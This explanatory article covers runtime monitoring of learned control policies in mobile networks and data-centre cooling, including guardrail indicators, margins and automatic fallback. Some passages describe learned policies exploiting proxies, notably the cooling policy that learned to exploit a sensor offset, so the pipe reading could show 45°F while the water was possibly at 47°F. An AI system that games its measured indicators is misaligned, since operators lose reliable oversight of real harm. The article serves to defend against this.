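# Monitoring learned policies against declared safety thresholds: indicators, acceptable change and automatic fallback

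## What a learned policy is and why it is watched while it runs

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that is produced by training on data or experience rather than written by an engineer. Mobile operators use such policies to put radio equipment to sleep, and Google has used one to control the cooling of its data centres. Runtime monitoring is a safeguard outside the policy. The company responsible measures the system while the policy controls it, compares the measurements with limits it set in advance, and switches to a simpler controller when the system crosses a limit.

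### Switching cells off at night

A cell is the area served by one set of radio equipment on a mast, or the equipment itself. Operators build enough cells for the busiest hour, but at three in the morning most carry little traffic and still draw nearly as much power. RCR Wireless News' *How could AI be used to conserve telco energy consumption?* (2026) reports that the radio network accounts for around 75% of a mobile site's power consumption, and that reported savings from automatic sleep range from 6% to 20%. It adds that fear of outages and angry customers long kept operators from trying it. GSMA's *Ericsson – Vodafone UK, AI solutions for improved 5G energy efficiency* describes a later trial by Vodafone UK and the equipment maker Ericsson, in which prediction software sends 5G radios into a hibernation that saves up to 70% of their energy.

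A hand-written rule for this job might put a cell to sleep between midnight and five when its load falls below 10%, and wake it when a neighbour's load passes 50%. Anyone can read the rule, explain each of its decisions and change a number. Its weakness is that the numbers rest on assumptions. *LDOS*, an ACM SIGOPS article on operating systems, blames fixed rules like this for poor decisions once workloads and hardware differ from what the designers expected.

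Reiss, Camps-Mur and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Guided ML for Energy Savings*, produced a learned counterpart from one month of a European operator's records. Every fifteen minutes, their program takes the load of one 5G cell and of the five 4G cells that cover the same area, and decides whether the 5G cell should be on or off for the next fifteen. The researchers worked out with hindsight when the 4G cells could have carried the traffic at 15 megabits per second per user, then fitted a large set of small decision trees to reproduce those answers. The rule is the combined score of all the trees, and the load thresholds and other numbers inside them came from the fitting, not from an engineer.

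### Reinforcement learning and what a reward leaves out

Reiss and colleagues could supply the right answers because they could see the whole month. Reinforcement learning trains a policy without being given the right answers. Ericsson's *Bringing reinforcement learning solutions to action in telecom networks* describes a loop in which the policy receives a description of the current situation (the state) and picks an action, and the environment returns a number (the reward) and a new state. Over many repetitions, training adjusts the policy so that the accumulated reward grows. Kumar (2026), in *SLA-Safe Energy Control for AI-Native NG-RAN Using Stability-Aware Constrained PPO*, applied this to seven simulated cells. The state holds each cell's load, queues, active users and current mode, along with recent service quality. Once a second, the action sets each cell to active, light sleep or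 deep sleep. The reward adds a term for service and subtracts terms for energy use and mode changes.

That one number rarely captures everything the operator cares about. In Kumar's simulation, an active cell uses 1.00 unit of energy and can carry 1.00 unit of traffic. Light sleep uses 0.60 and can carry 0.70, while deep sleep uses 0.30 and can carry 0.35. Suppose a simplified reward gives one point per unit of energy saved and subtracts one point per unit of traffic lost. With traffic at 0.40, light sleep loses no traffic and scores 0.40. Deep sleep saves 0.70 units of energy and loses 0.05 units of traffic, so it scores higher, at 0.65, although an eighth of the traffic goes unserved. Light sleep scores higher only if the penalty exceeds 6 points per unit of lost traffic, and with traffic at 0.36 the penalty has to exceed 30. Under any penalty on total traffic, a unit lost from emergency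 calls also counts the same as a unit lost from software updates.

*How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about operating systems, where it is hard to encode every bad state in the function that training optimises. One remedy is to build limits into the training. Kumar set limits on delay, throughput and service violations, each with a penalty that grows for as long as the policy breaks that limit. The table compares the results, with savings relative to leaving every cell on.

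| Controller | Energy saved, normal traffic | Service violations, normal traffic | Energy saved, heavy traffic | Service violations, heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written threshold rule | 57.0% | 0% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Learned, no explicit service limits | 66.1% | 83.8% | 15.6% | 99.9% |
| Learned on normal traffic only | 56.7% | 0.04% | 8.1% | 47.4% |
| Learned with limits, on both kinds of traffic | 41.4% | 0.7% | 10.5% | 0% |

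The policy without limits saved the most energy but broke the service terms most of the time. Adding limits fixed this, at least in the simulator. In normal traffic, however, the threshold rule saved more energy than the policy with limits and caused no violations, though it switched cells more than twice as often. A variant with separate thresholds for sleeping and waking removed most of the switching and saved slightly more energy than the original rule, but in heavy traffic it left every cell on and saved nothing. A trained policy is not guaranteed to outperform a decent hand-written rule, which is a good reason to keep the old rule installed.

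### The terms and the loop

The operator is the person or organisation responsible for the system, here the mobile company. It judges the system by key performance indicators (indicators), which are measured quantities such as the share of calls that drop. An indicator's baseline is the value it has, or would have, without the learned policy. Suppose 0.40% of night-time calls drop while the hand-written rule is in control, so the baseline is 0.40%. The margin is the largest worsening the operator will accept. Here it is 0.10 percentage points, which puts the limit at 0.50%.

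The monitor measures the indicators while the policy runs and checks whether any has crossed its limit. If it detects that dropped calls have reached 0.58%, that finding is a breach, and control passes to the fallback, which is a simpler or older controller or a safe state. For the mobile company, the fallback could be the hand-written rule or keeping every cell on. In a rollback, by contrast, the operator restores an earlier version of the learned policy or its settings, such as last month's, so a learned policy stays in control.

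Monitoring is a loop of six steps: declare, measure, compare, decide, switch, revise. Before the policy takes control, the operator declares the indicators, the margins and the fallback. During the night the monitor measures calls and drops and compares them with the baseline, perhaps using similar cells that still run the old rule. Deciding whether a difference is a breach is hard when there are few calls. Out of 2,000 calls, drop rates of 0.40% and 0.58% mean 8 and about 12 dropped calls, a gap that chance could easily produce. Out of 200,000 calls, the same rates mean 800 and 1,160 dropped calls, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. If the monitor declares a breach, the system switches to the fallback. Engineers then look for the cause, revise the policy or the limits, and decide whether the policy may return, which starts the loop again.

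In *Uncertainty-Aware Zero-Touch Drift Management for Trustworthy DRL in 5G/6G Networks*, Ameur, Brik and Ksentini describe a fully automatic version in which a detected change triggers a rule-based fallback and retraining. Their reference values come from the last phase of the policy's own training, so comparing against them can show that the policy no longer performs as it once did. Finding out whether the network would do better without the policy requires a baseline from the network running without it.

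The arrangement is older than learned controllers. In the 1990s, control engineers developed the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a simple one they trust and switches between them. Later work, including Microsoft's SOL framework for learned agents, applied the idea to computer systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still builds its runtime layer on Simplex.

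### Why testing beforehand is not enough

Reiss and colleagues trained a policy on two weeks of data and used the third week to tune it to an outage limit, which caps wrong switch-offs as a share of the intervals in which the cell should have stayed on. They then replayed the fourth week. The policy tuned to stay under 10% came out at 10.5%, and the one tuned to 5% came out at 5.1%. Only the policy tuned to the strictest limit, 3%, stayed within it. The overshoots were small, but they appeared after just one more week, with no dramatic change in the network.

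Larger changes do more damage. Rotman, in *Tackling Deployability Challenges in ML-Powered Networks*, reports on a policy that picks the picture quality of streamed video. After training on connections recorded in Belgium, it scored worse than random choice on Norwegian ones, and a simple hand-written method beat it throughout. Kumar's policy trained only on normal traffic would have passed a test on such traffic, with 0.04% violations, but the rate rose to 47% when traffic grew heavy.

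Policies developed in simulators can work in live networks. Ericsson reports that policies from simulators and emulators raised download speeds by 12% in one live network and cut transmission power by 20% in another. Telenor's *How can AI ensure a smarter and more sustainable future for networks?* gives preliminary figures of 3% extra energy savings and 17% fewer violations of a 20-megabit limit for a policy the company trained in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network. Such figures hold for the live network only to the extent that the twin resembles it.

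Tests can easily miss problems caused by faulty sensors because test data tend to be clean. *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines for Sleep Control in Mobile Networks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the controller knows each user's current radio conditions accurately. In a live network, those measurements may be wrong. If a load counter sticks at 3%, a policy that passed every test can put a crowded cell to sleep.

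The same simulation illustrates the problem with proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what the operator wants. Levina and colleagues set limits on long-run averages of lost packets and throughput, and gave some versions of the policy a memory of past violations. The version with the longest memory saved the most energy. It ran close to the limit and used the violations it was allowed, letting service get worse for a while in difficult conditions. This was good performance by the researchers' criteria. But if an operator were using the average as a proxy for every customer getting acceptable service every night, the policy would fail to meet that goal and the average wouldn't show it.

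Some policies also keep learning after release, so the version in control soon differs from the one that was tested. Rotman describes how Puffer, a research service that streams American television, retrains its policy every day on the previous fourteen days of data. Continued learning can be useful because, as Ericsson notes, radio conditions can change within seconds and make a fixed policy obsolete. But Ericsson also warns of catastrophic forgetting, in which a policy loses an earlier skill while learning a new one.

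### What a proof covers

A formal proof covers every situation that a mathematical model allows, while a test covers only the situations somebody tried. This is a large advantage when failures are rare but serious. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, writes such claims in the form P → [α]Q, where α is a program that describes both the controller and its physical surroundings. The formula means that if P holds at the start, Q holds after every possible run of α. Engineers have used this logic to verify ground robots, railway systems and an airborne collision-avoidance system. Rotman points out that proofs are also feasible for most learned policies in networking, because they use fairly small neural networks.

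A proof applies only where its assumptions hold, as Platzer's introductory example of a bouncing ball shows. The first version of the formula, that a ball starting at height H never rises above H, is false because it leaves the starting speed open and somebody might throw the ball upwards. Platzer adds assumptions, among them a starting speed of zero, which make the theorem true but exclude a thrown ball. A proof about sleeping cells would likewise need assumptions about crowds, weather, handsets and broken equipment. If it assumed at most 60 users per cell, it would not cover a busier night, such as that of a football final. For operating systems, Saxena and colleagues conclude that monitoring at run time remains necessary, because a good model is hard to build and real behaviour may depart from it anyway.

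Proof and monitoring also work well together. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) proves that any controller is safe if it stays within certain bounds, then derives from the proof a condition that a monitor can check at each decision, so the neural network itself can remain an unproved black box. In a simple case, the car's position p must stay above zero, and each new velocity v must satisfy p + Tv > 0, where T is the time until the next decision. If p is 10 metres and T is half a second, a velocity of −15 metres per second passes (10 − 7.5 = 2.5) and −25 fails (10 − 12.5 = −2.5). The guarantee still depends on the car moving as the proof assumes, which a monitor can also check.

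### What a monitor cannot do

A monitor can detect only problems that affect what it measures. The dropped-call rate, for example, counts calls that began and then broke off. A phone that finds no signal under a sleeping cell never starts a call, so it isn't counted, and the rate can stay low while customers have no service. If the policy and the monitor read the same load counter and it gets stuck, both will use incorrect load data.

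Monitors also declare a breach only some time after harm begins, a gap called the detection delay. If indicators arrive every fifteen minutes and the monitor waits for two bad readings in a row, it declares a breach at 00:30 at the earliest for harm that begins at 00:01. The delay matters more when nobody can undo the action. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) separates two cases. In the first, a decision is wrong, and the monitor can discard it before it reaches the equipment, so the fallback recovers fully. In the second, the world departs from the model, and the monitor can detect this only from its physical effects, after it has begun. A command to put the last awake cell in a district to sleep is an example of the first case, and a sudden crowd is an example of the second.

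Prediction can recover some of that time. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) presents a monitor that uses the current state to compute a region containing every state the system could reach within a short time, then checks whether the safety condition holds throughout that region. Ameur and colleagues instead track the uncertainty in the choices of the policy's neural network, because they expect that uncertainty to rise before service suffers. Both approaches depend on a forecast, and a forecast needs a model of the system, which has the same weakness that limits a proof.

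## Choosing which indicators to guard

Before the policy takes control, the operator lists the harms it could cause and chooses indicators for them. In a large building's cooling plant, a bad policy might leave tenants in hot or damp rooms, or wear out a chiller, the machine that cools the water circulating through the building, by constantly starting and stopping it. For each harm, the operator looks for a measurement that would change if the harm occurred, then notes how soon it would change and which people or machines it does not cover.

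The operator then compares the list with the policy's reward. Training on an energy reward favours anything that saves energy, so whatever could be damaged by using less energy for cooling needs a guardrail metric, an indicator that the policy need not improve but must not worsen beyond a declared amount. Equipment outside the policy's control also belongs on the list, since one machine can save energy by leaving more work to another. Finally, the operator checks the draft limits against records of the old controller. A limit that the old controller broke every week without complaint is probably wrong. The operator decides separately on margins, which set how far each indicator may move.

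### Inputs, outputs and the system

A monitor can check the data that enter the policy, the commands that leave it, or the behaviour of the system it controls. Saxena and colleagues' list of properties for operating systems includes checks of each kind.

Input checks test whether readings are plausible and whether they resemble the training data. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for hotels in which a learned policy sets how far to open the chilled-water valve of each air-conditioning unit. A separate model forecasts temperatures, and before it is trained on the readings, software fills in missing values and clips temperatures to a physically possible range. A range check like this does not catch a sensor stuck at a believable 22°C. A plausible reading can also be unlike the training data. If outdoor temperatures in that data ran from 5 to 33°C, a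 reading of 38°C may be accurate, but the policy was not trained on days that hot. Kumar's policy trained only on normal traffic failed on unfamiliar inputs, and a check on traffic load could have flagged the problem before service suffered. Unfamiliar inputs don't prove harm, however, because the policy may still handle them well.

Output checks test whether a command is allowed. In Ali and colleagues' system, a valve can move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes. If it stands at 40% and the policy requests 90%, it moves to 50%. The rule is not learned, so further training cannot loosen it. But an allowed command can still be a bad one. For example, the policy could close the valve from 40% in four allowed steps.

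Another useful indicator is whether the equipment carried out the command. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) describe running a learned heating policy for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. They recommend reading back the thermostat's setting after each command, because a lost connection can leave the old setting in place while the log records the new one. A policy that keeps learning would then learn from an action that was never carried out.

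Measurements of the system itself, such as room temperatures, are the closest to the harm but also the hardest to interpret, because they depend on weather, occupancy and broken equipment as well as on the policy.

### Early and late indicators

An early indicator changes before the harm occurs, and a late indicator changes during or after it. When cooling fails in a data centre, the chilled water warms first. Next, the air warms in the cold aisle, the corridor that supplies the servers with cooling air, and then the servers slow down or switch off. An alarm on the water leaves time to act, but it may be false because slightly warmer water is harmless on a mild day. Server alarms are rarely false but come too late to protect the servers.

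The old controller's records can show whether an early indicator is reliable. Suppose the water passed 9°C 20 times last summer. If the cold aisle overheated after 15 of those times, the water temperature is a useful warning. If it overheated after only one, most alarms would be false. The operator should also count how often the aisle overheated without the water first passing 9°C. The table lists some possible indicators for an air-conditioned office building.

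| Indicator | Where the monitor takes it | When it changes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor temperature outside the training range | Input | Before the policy acts | Faults inside the plant |
| Valve commands stuck at 0% or 100% | Output | As the policy acts | Harm from ordinary-looking commands |
| Chilled-water temperature | System | Before the rooms warm up | A broken fan in one room |
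| Temperature of the warmest room | System | As occupants become uncomfortable | Humidity and draughts |
| Complaints | System | After occupants have been uncomfortable | People who never complain |

### How a proxy misleads

Nearly every entry in such a list is a proxy. Room temperature is a proxy for comfort, and it was an unreliable one in Mulayim and colleagues' trial. The occupants could report discomfort in a survey at any time, and they did so three times in the month. The first report came on the second day, when the policy had let the house get cold. On the other two occasions, the thermostat setting and the measured temperature were both 18°C, which was the occupants' declared preference for that time. A monitor that guarded only the gap between measured and preferred temperature would have detected no problem on those two occasions.

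In the same trial, energy use was a misleading proxy for efficiency. The learned policy used 20.9% less energy than a constant setting after an adjustment for the weather. But it also kept the house cooler, at 18.3°C on average against 19.9°C, and a cooler house needs less heat under any controller. When the researchers adjusted for the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature instead, the saving fell to 8.0%. A more conventional controller, which plans ahead with a model of the house, saved 18.1% on the first measure and 11.3% on the second. The ranking of the two controllers reversed between the measures, although the differences between them were not statistically significant.

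Proxies cause the same problem in a reward function. Ali and colleagues penalise energy use above a target but give no bonus for going below it, because with a bonus a policy could score well by closing the valve and letting the rooms become uncomfortable.

### Limits on actions and limits on outcomes

An action limit restricts the command, and software can enforce it before the command reaches the equipment. Mulayim and colleagues, for instance, blocked every thermostat setting below 17°C. An outcome limit restricts the result of the command, such as room temperature. Software can only predict or observe that result, because it also depends on the weather and the heat pump.

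Action limits are more dependable, so they should cover as much of the list as possible, though they usually reduce performance somewhat. In *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, Jadhav and Liu (2026) simulated the water cooling of the Frontier supercomputer, using conventional optimisation rather than a learned policy. Adjusting water flow and temperature freely saved 30.1% of the cooling energy. Limiting how fast the equipment could change reduced the saving to 27.8%, a modest loss for protecting the pumps from abrupt changes. But action limits can't replace outcome limits, because a chiller with a clogged heat exchanger may deliver warm water even when every command it received was within the limits.

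### The DeepMind, Google and Trane trial

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-documented attempt to write such a list for a learned policy. It describes a trial by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building management systems. The policy controlled the chiller plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes it chose 12 settings, including water temperatures, pump flow and how many pumps to run. Its reward was just the negative of the energy used.

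Everything else that mattered had to go into the limits, and the engineers and facility managers set 59 limits on actions and 24 on outcomes. The managers could easily tell whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance, let alone write the list as inequalities. One temperature limit depended on six other quantities, some of them measurements and others values the managers could change.

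At each step, the software generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed the action limits. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use and the 24 limited outcomes for each combination over the next 15 minutes. The networks had the same design and learned from the same data, but they started from different random values and received the data in a different order. Where they disagreed, the software treated the prediction as uncertain. It kept a combination only if every outcome with an upper limit satisfied

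μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their spread (the standard deviation), u is the limit and α is a multiplier, which the team set to 1.

Suppose the supply water must not exceed 45°F. For one combination, the networks predict a peak of 44.2°F on average, with a spread of 0.5°F. The sum is 44.7°F, so the software keeps that combination. Another has the same average but a spread of 1.1°F, and the software rejects it because the sum is 45.3°F. With a multiplier of 2 on the spread, the first combination would reach 45.2°F and be rejected too. A larger multiplier gives more protection but leaves the policy fewer options. From the remaining combinations, the software usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again after a penalty for spread. In 5% of steps, it tried a promising but less certain one to learn more.

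This filter is pessimistic only when its ten networks disagree. All ten learned from the same records, so they could agree and still be wrong. Luo and colleagues found an example in their early models. The old controller had rarely varied its settings, so the models learned to predict from the state of the plant, and their predictions often did not depend on the proposed action at all. A filter built on such a model cannot separate safe actions from unsafe ones. The usual measure of prediction error did not reveal the problem. The team found it by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with the effect engineers expected.

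The 15-minute horizon was also too short for deciding when to stop a chiller. A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so stopping one safely required knowing the demand for the next two hours. The team left that decision to hand-written rules.

#### The test and its results

To measure the savings, the team alternated daily between the learned policy and Trane's hand-written controller for three months at each site, so both ran in similar weather and on a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. The team discarded the first two hours after each handover, when the plant still reflected the previous controller's decisions. Two hours may be too short in other buildings, such as one whose thick concrete floors stay cool overnight.

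Alternating between the controllers does not give them identical conditions, so the team also grouped the hours by outdoor temperature and cooling demand and compared the controllers only within each group. It then averaged the savings, weighting each group by its share of the test time. For example, if the policy saved 15% in mild hours, which made up 60% of the test, and 5% in hot hours, which made up the other 40%, the overall saving would be 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11%.

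The measured savings were about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. The comparison was demanding because engineers had tuned the hand-written controller beforehand. The learned policy also kept to the outcome limits about as often as the old controller did. A test like this cannot detect slow damage, because both controllers used the same chillers and any extra wear caused by one would also have affected the days when the other was running.

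#### When the limits were wrong

At some steps the filter left no combination, and control went back to the hand-written controller. The cause was often a conflict between limits that each made sense alone. Suppose one limit requires at least 1,500 gallons of water a minute for every running chiller, another requires three running chillers on hot days, and a third caps the total flow at 4,000 gallons a minute. On a hot day the plant would need at least 4,500 gallons a minute, which is over the cap.

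Other limits were too tight, and both the learned policy and the old controller broke them. Luo and colleagues also found that the old controller took actions that the learned policy would have chosen if the limits hadn't denied them. They worked with Trane to relax such limits. An operator can find many of these errors before launch by replaying the old controller's records, as described above, and counting how many actions the limits allow at each recorded step. However, the old controller breaking a limit doesn't always prove that the limit is wrong, because the controller may have been causing harm that nobody had measured.

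### Live cooling trials since 2022

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the longest published trial with detailed measurements, carried out in a commercial data centre in China. The researchers trained a policy entirely on past records and used it to set the fans and water valves of the cooling units in two server rooms. The data centre's operator first allowed the policy to control four units per room, then six, and finally all ten or eleven. Over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, the researchers observed no breach of the 25°C limit on cold-aisle temperature.

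They report that the policy cut the cooling units' energy use, relative to the servers', by 14% to 21%. Under the old controllers, the units in one room used about 6.0 kilowatt-hours for every 100 used by the servers. When the policy controlled every unit, they used between 4.9 and 5.1. This comparison is weaker than Luo and colleagues' alternating days, because the figures for the old controllers come from two days in May and those for full control by the policy come from September to November. The policy also did better in a separate comparison of two consecutive two-week runs.

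The policy saved energy mainly by slowing the fans and opening the water valves slightly more. This could have shifted energy use to the upstream pumps and chillers, which are not counted in the 14% to 21% saving. Zhan and colleagues therefore checked the speed of the chilled-water pumps and the temperature of the arriving water before and after the policy took over, and found no noticeable change. That is good evidence against a large shift, although a meter on the chillers would have tested it more directly.

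Meta has run a policy in live control for longer. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot that began in 2021. A policy trained in a simulator sets the airflow for one data-centre region. The company reports using 20% less fan energy and 4% less water, with temperatures always within specification, but gives much less detail about the comparison behind these figures than Luo and colleagues do.

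Work from 2026 is more varied. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) reviews a trial by Silvestri and colleagues in a real building over a two-month cooling season. The learned policy improved temperature control by 68% over the best hand-written controller without using more energy, so the gain was in comfort. In *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), Zhang, Yan and colleagues report savings of up to 4.09% in case studies on a real data-centre cooling system. They used a simulated copy of the system to evaluate policies in advance. Ali and colleagues' hotel policy, published in November 2026, has so far run only in shadow on 104 units, meaning that the system records its recommendations without carrying them out. The researchers claim no comfort or energy results for it.

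These percentages aren't directly comparable because they cover different equipment. Meta's 20% is for supply fans, Zhan and colleagues' figures are for the cooling units in two rooms, and Luo and colleagues' are for whole chiller plants. Together they show that learned policies can save energy in live buildings while staying within the limits people chose to declare.

### How a list fails

A policy may harm something that no indicator on the list measures. Water is a likely example. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) examined 28 studies of data-centre control and found none that accounted for water withdrawal. The review worked from abstracts, so some of the papers may mention water later in the text, but it was evidently not a main concern. Such an omission shows up outside the monitor, in complaints, in another team's measurements,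 or in a site-wide bill that falls by less than the policy's own figures predict. The open survey in Mulayim and colleagues' house revealed discomfort that no temperature limit covered. Operators should therefore keep a channel for unanticipated complaints and add an indicator when a complaint proves justified.

An average can also hide a breach of the limit in part of a system. The cooling water of the Frontier supercomputer flows through three parallel loops, which receive 24.4%, 25.8% and 49.8% of the total. Jadhav and Liu calculate how much the water warms in each loop by dividing the loop's heat by its flow and by the heat capacity of water, about 4.18 kilojoules per kilogram per degree. Suppose 200 kilograms of water a second enter at 25°C and each loop has to remove 4 megawatts. The water then leaves the loops at about 44.6, 43.5 and 34.6°C, and its temperature after mixing is about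 39.4°C. If the limit were 42°C, a monitor on the mixed water would not raise an alarm, even though two of the three loops were too hot. Jadhav and Liu therefore require each loop to meet the limit separately.

An average can hide violations in a single room, hour or group of customers. The remedy is to break the indicator down in these ways and to guard the worst value or the share of cases beyond the limit as well as the average. Meta, for example, tracks both the average and the maximum temperature of the cold aisle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, a 2026 case study of a learned policy in a real home, reports that the only comfort violations were brief peaks of less than 1°C above the limit in the bathroom and dressing area. These were minor, but an average over the whole home could have hidden larger ones too.

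Finally, a policy may improve an indicator without improving what it measures. In Luo and colleagues' trial, one sensor on the shared supply pipe determined whether the water met its 45°F limit, while each chiller controlled its output using its own sensor. At times a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the one on the pipe. The policy learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced a reading of 45°F on the pipe and saved energy. Luo and colleagues regard this as a useful correction for a badly calibrated sensor, and they are right if the chiller's sensor was the faulty one. But if the pipe's sensor was reading 2°F too low, the water was actually at 47°F and the policy had learned to break the limit without the data showing a breach.

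This failure shows up when two measurements that should agree drift apart, or when complaints rise while the guarded indicator looks normal. Luo and colleagues saw the mismatch by plotting one sensor against the other when only one chiller was running. A second measurement is most useful when the policy neither receives it nor earns reward from it, because training then cannot directly exploit its errors. Ali and colleagues plan to judge energy savings this way, using a separate model of the building's normal consumption that takes no signals from the policy.

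## Setting how much each indicator may change

After choosing its indicators, the operator must decide how far each may worsen. In mobile networks, no standard sets this limit. 3GPP's *Management and orchestration; Energy efficiency of 5G* (2025), a draft from the body that writes mobile-network standards, leaves the operator to decide how much energy saving may affect coverage, capacity and quality of service. The operator therefore chooses a margin and records enough detail for a program to check it and a colleague to question it later.

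### A complete specification

Nine fields cover what the program and the colleague need. The table fills them in for the earlier example of dropped calls under a policy that puts cells to sleep, and adds more invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Dropped calls as a share of calls that began |
| Direction of harm | Up |
| Baseline | 0.40%, from similar cells under the hand-written rule |
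| Margin | 0.10 percentage points, so the limit is 0.50% |
| Time window | All calls between midnight and 5 a.m., one night at a time |
| Part of the system covered | The 300 cells of one district, including those that never sleep |
| Action on breach | Return the district to the hand-written rule and alert the engineer on duty |
| Person responsible | Head of radio operations |
| Date of review | 1 March 2027, or sooner if the equipment or the policy changes |

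A margin can miss a short period of poor performance if the indicator is averaged over a long time window. If 1.2% of calls drop in one hour and 0.3% in each of the other four, with equal traffic each hour, the night averages 0.48% and stays within the limit, even though the rate in the bad hour was three times the baseline. The company could add a row that caps any single hour at 1%. The hourly limit has to be looser because an hour contains fewer calls than a night.

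The action should be fully specified in advance, so that nobody has to decide what to do when an alarm goes off. It can come in stages, for example by barring the policy from putting more cells to sleep when dropped calls reach 0.45% and removing it at 0.50%. The person responsible is the one who may change the limit and is accountable for it. If nobody is named, the engineers who receive the alarms may end up loosening the limit. The review date matters because baselines improve. If new equipment halves dropped calls to 0.20%, an old limit of 0.50% lets them rise to two and a half times the new baseline.

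Part of this table already has a machine-readable form. A standard published by ETSI (2026), the European telecommunications standards body, defines a threshold monitor that operators can create in their network-management software. The operator specifies the measurements, the part of the network, the interval between readings and one or more thresholds. In 3GPP's code, each threshold has a direction (up, down or both), a value and a hysteresis, which is a band around the value that prevents repeated notifications when a reading hovers near it. The software sends a notification when a measurement crosses the threshold. The value is a fixed number, so the operator must calculate it from the baseline and margin. The operator must also record its reasons, the person responsible and the review date elsewhere.

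### Absolute limits, relative margins and non-inferiority margins

An absolute limit is a fixed value that doesn't depend on the baseline. A relative margin is a percentage of the baseline. An operator can also state a margin as a fixed difference from the baseline, in percentage points if the indicator is a rate. The table shows the highest dropped-call rate that each allows.

| Baseline | Absolute limit of 2% | Relative margin of 5% | Margin of 0.1 percentage points |
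|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20% | 2% | 0.21% | 0.30% |
| 0.50% | 2% | 0.525% | 0.60% |
| 3.00% | 2%, already broken | 3.15% | 3.10% |

At a baseline of 0.50%, 500 of every 100,000 calls drop. The relative margin allows 25 more, the fixed difference 100 more and the absolute limit 1,500 more. The relative margin is stricter than the fixed difference for baselines below 2%, and the two are equal at 2%.

Absolute limits need no baseline and suit harms that depend on the level itself, such as heat in a machine, but they let a good system become much worse. A relative margin adjusts to cells with different baselines, but for rare events it is too small to check. At a baseline of 0.20%, a 5% margin is one extra dropped call in 10,000. A margin in percentage points gives every extra dropped call the same weight wherever it happens, which is usually what a company wants when it counts annoyed customers.

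The operator should write out the unit of each margin, whether it is relative or absolute. Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* uses the example of a 1% margin on an app's crash rate, then explains it as an increase of 1 percentage point. If the crash rate is 0.5%, a relative margin of 1% allows it to rise to 0.505%, while a margin of 1 percentage point allows 1.5%, three times the original rate.

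A non-inferiority margin is an amount of worsening, in either unit, that people agree in advance to tolerate. The idea comes from drug trials. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), a new drug passes only if the trial rules out a loss as large as the margin. Suppose a trial of the sleep policy finds 0.04 percentage points more dropped calls, with a plausible range from 0.04 fewer to 0.12 more. With a margin of 0.10, the policy fails even though the average loss is below the margin, because the range extends to 0.12. If more data narrow the range to between 0.01 fewer and 0.09 more, the policy passes.

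A monitor that triggers only on proof of harm would have left the policy running in both cases. Non-inferiority tests therefore suit decisions to give a policy control or extend it to another district, when the operator can still wait for data. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify applies these tests to new features of its app. Each guardrail metric has its own margin, and all of them must pass. Spotify also tests every metric for deterioration. It advises teams new to guardrails to begin with deterioration tests, which need no margin, because inexperienced teams tend to choose margins so tight that they block good changes or so loose that they miss harm.

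### Where the number comes from

Normal variation sets the smallest practical margin. If the nightly dropped-call rate averages 0.40% under the old rule and usually lies between 0.34% and 0.46%, a margin of 0.03 percentage points would raise alarms on many nights when nothing was wrong. Measuring over a week or a larger district reduces the variation, which makes a smaller margin practical. The largest acceptable margin has to come from the other sources, because normal variation doesn't show how much harm customers should have to accept.

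#### Contracts and regulation

Contracts and regulations often contain absolute limits. In Peru, the telecommunications regulator OSIPTEL formerly limited dropped calls to 2% and failed call attempts to 3%. Its current rules, as OSIPTEL (2025) summarises them, class both indicators as informative and make minimum internet speed mandatory. Gadgerss (2021) reported that the regulator had adopted a 70% threshold for the guaranteed minimum speed of broadband, which is 14 megabits per second on a 20-megabit contract. If customers get 16 megabits per second under the old controller, the learned policy can reduce their speed by at most 2 megabits per second.

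Such a limit sets a maximum for the margin, but it is not a reason to allow a margin that large. With a baseline of 0.40%, for example, the former Peruvian limit would have let dropped calls increase fivefold.

#### The cost of harm against the gain

Suppose the policy saves $600 of electricity a night in a district with 200,000 night-time calls, and the company estimates that each dropped call costs it $2, mostly because some customers eventually leave. The saving pays for 300 extra dropped calls, or 0.15 percentage points. If the company set the margin there, a policy running at the limit would produce no net gain. A margin of 0.10 percentage points allows 200 extra dropped calls, which cost $400 and leave a gain of $200.

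The result depends heavily on the $2 figure, which is hard to estimate and wrong for some calls. Emergency calls need their own indicator and limit, because no plausible saving on electricity offsets losing one.

#### Physical limits

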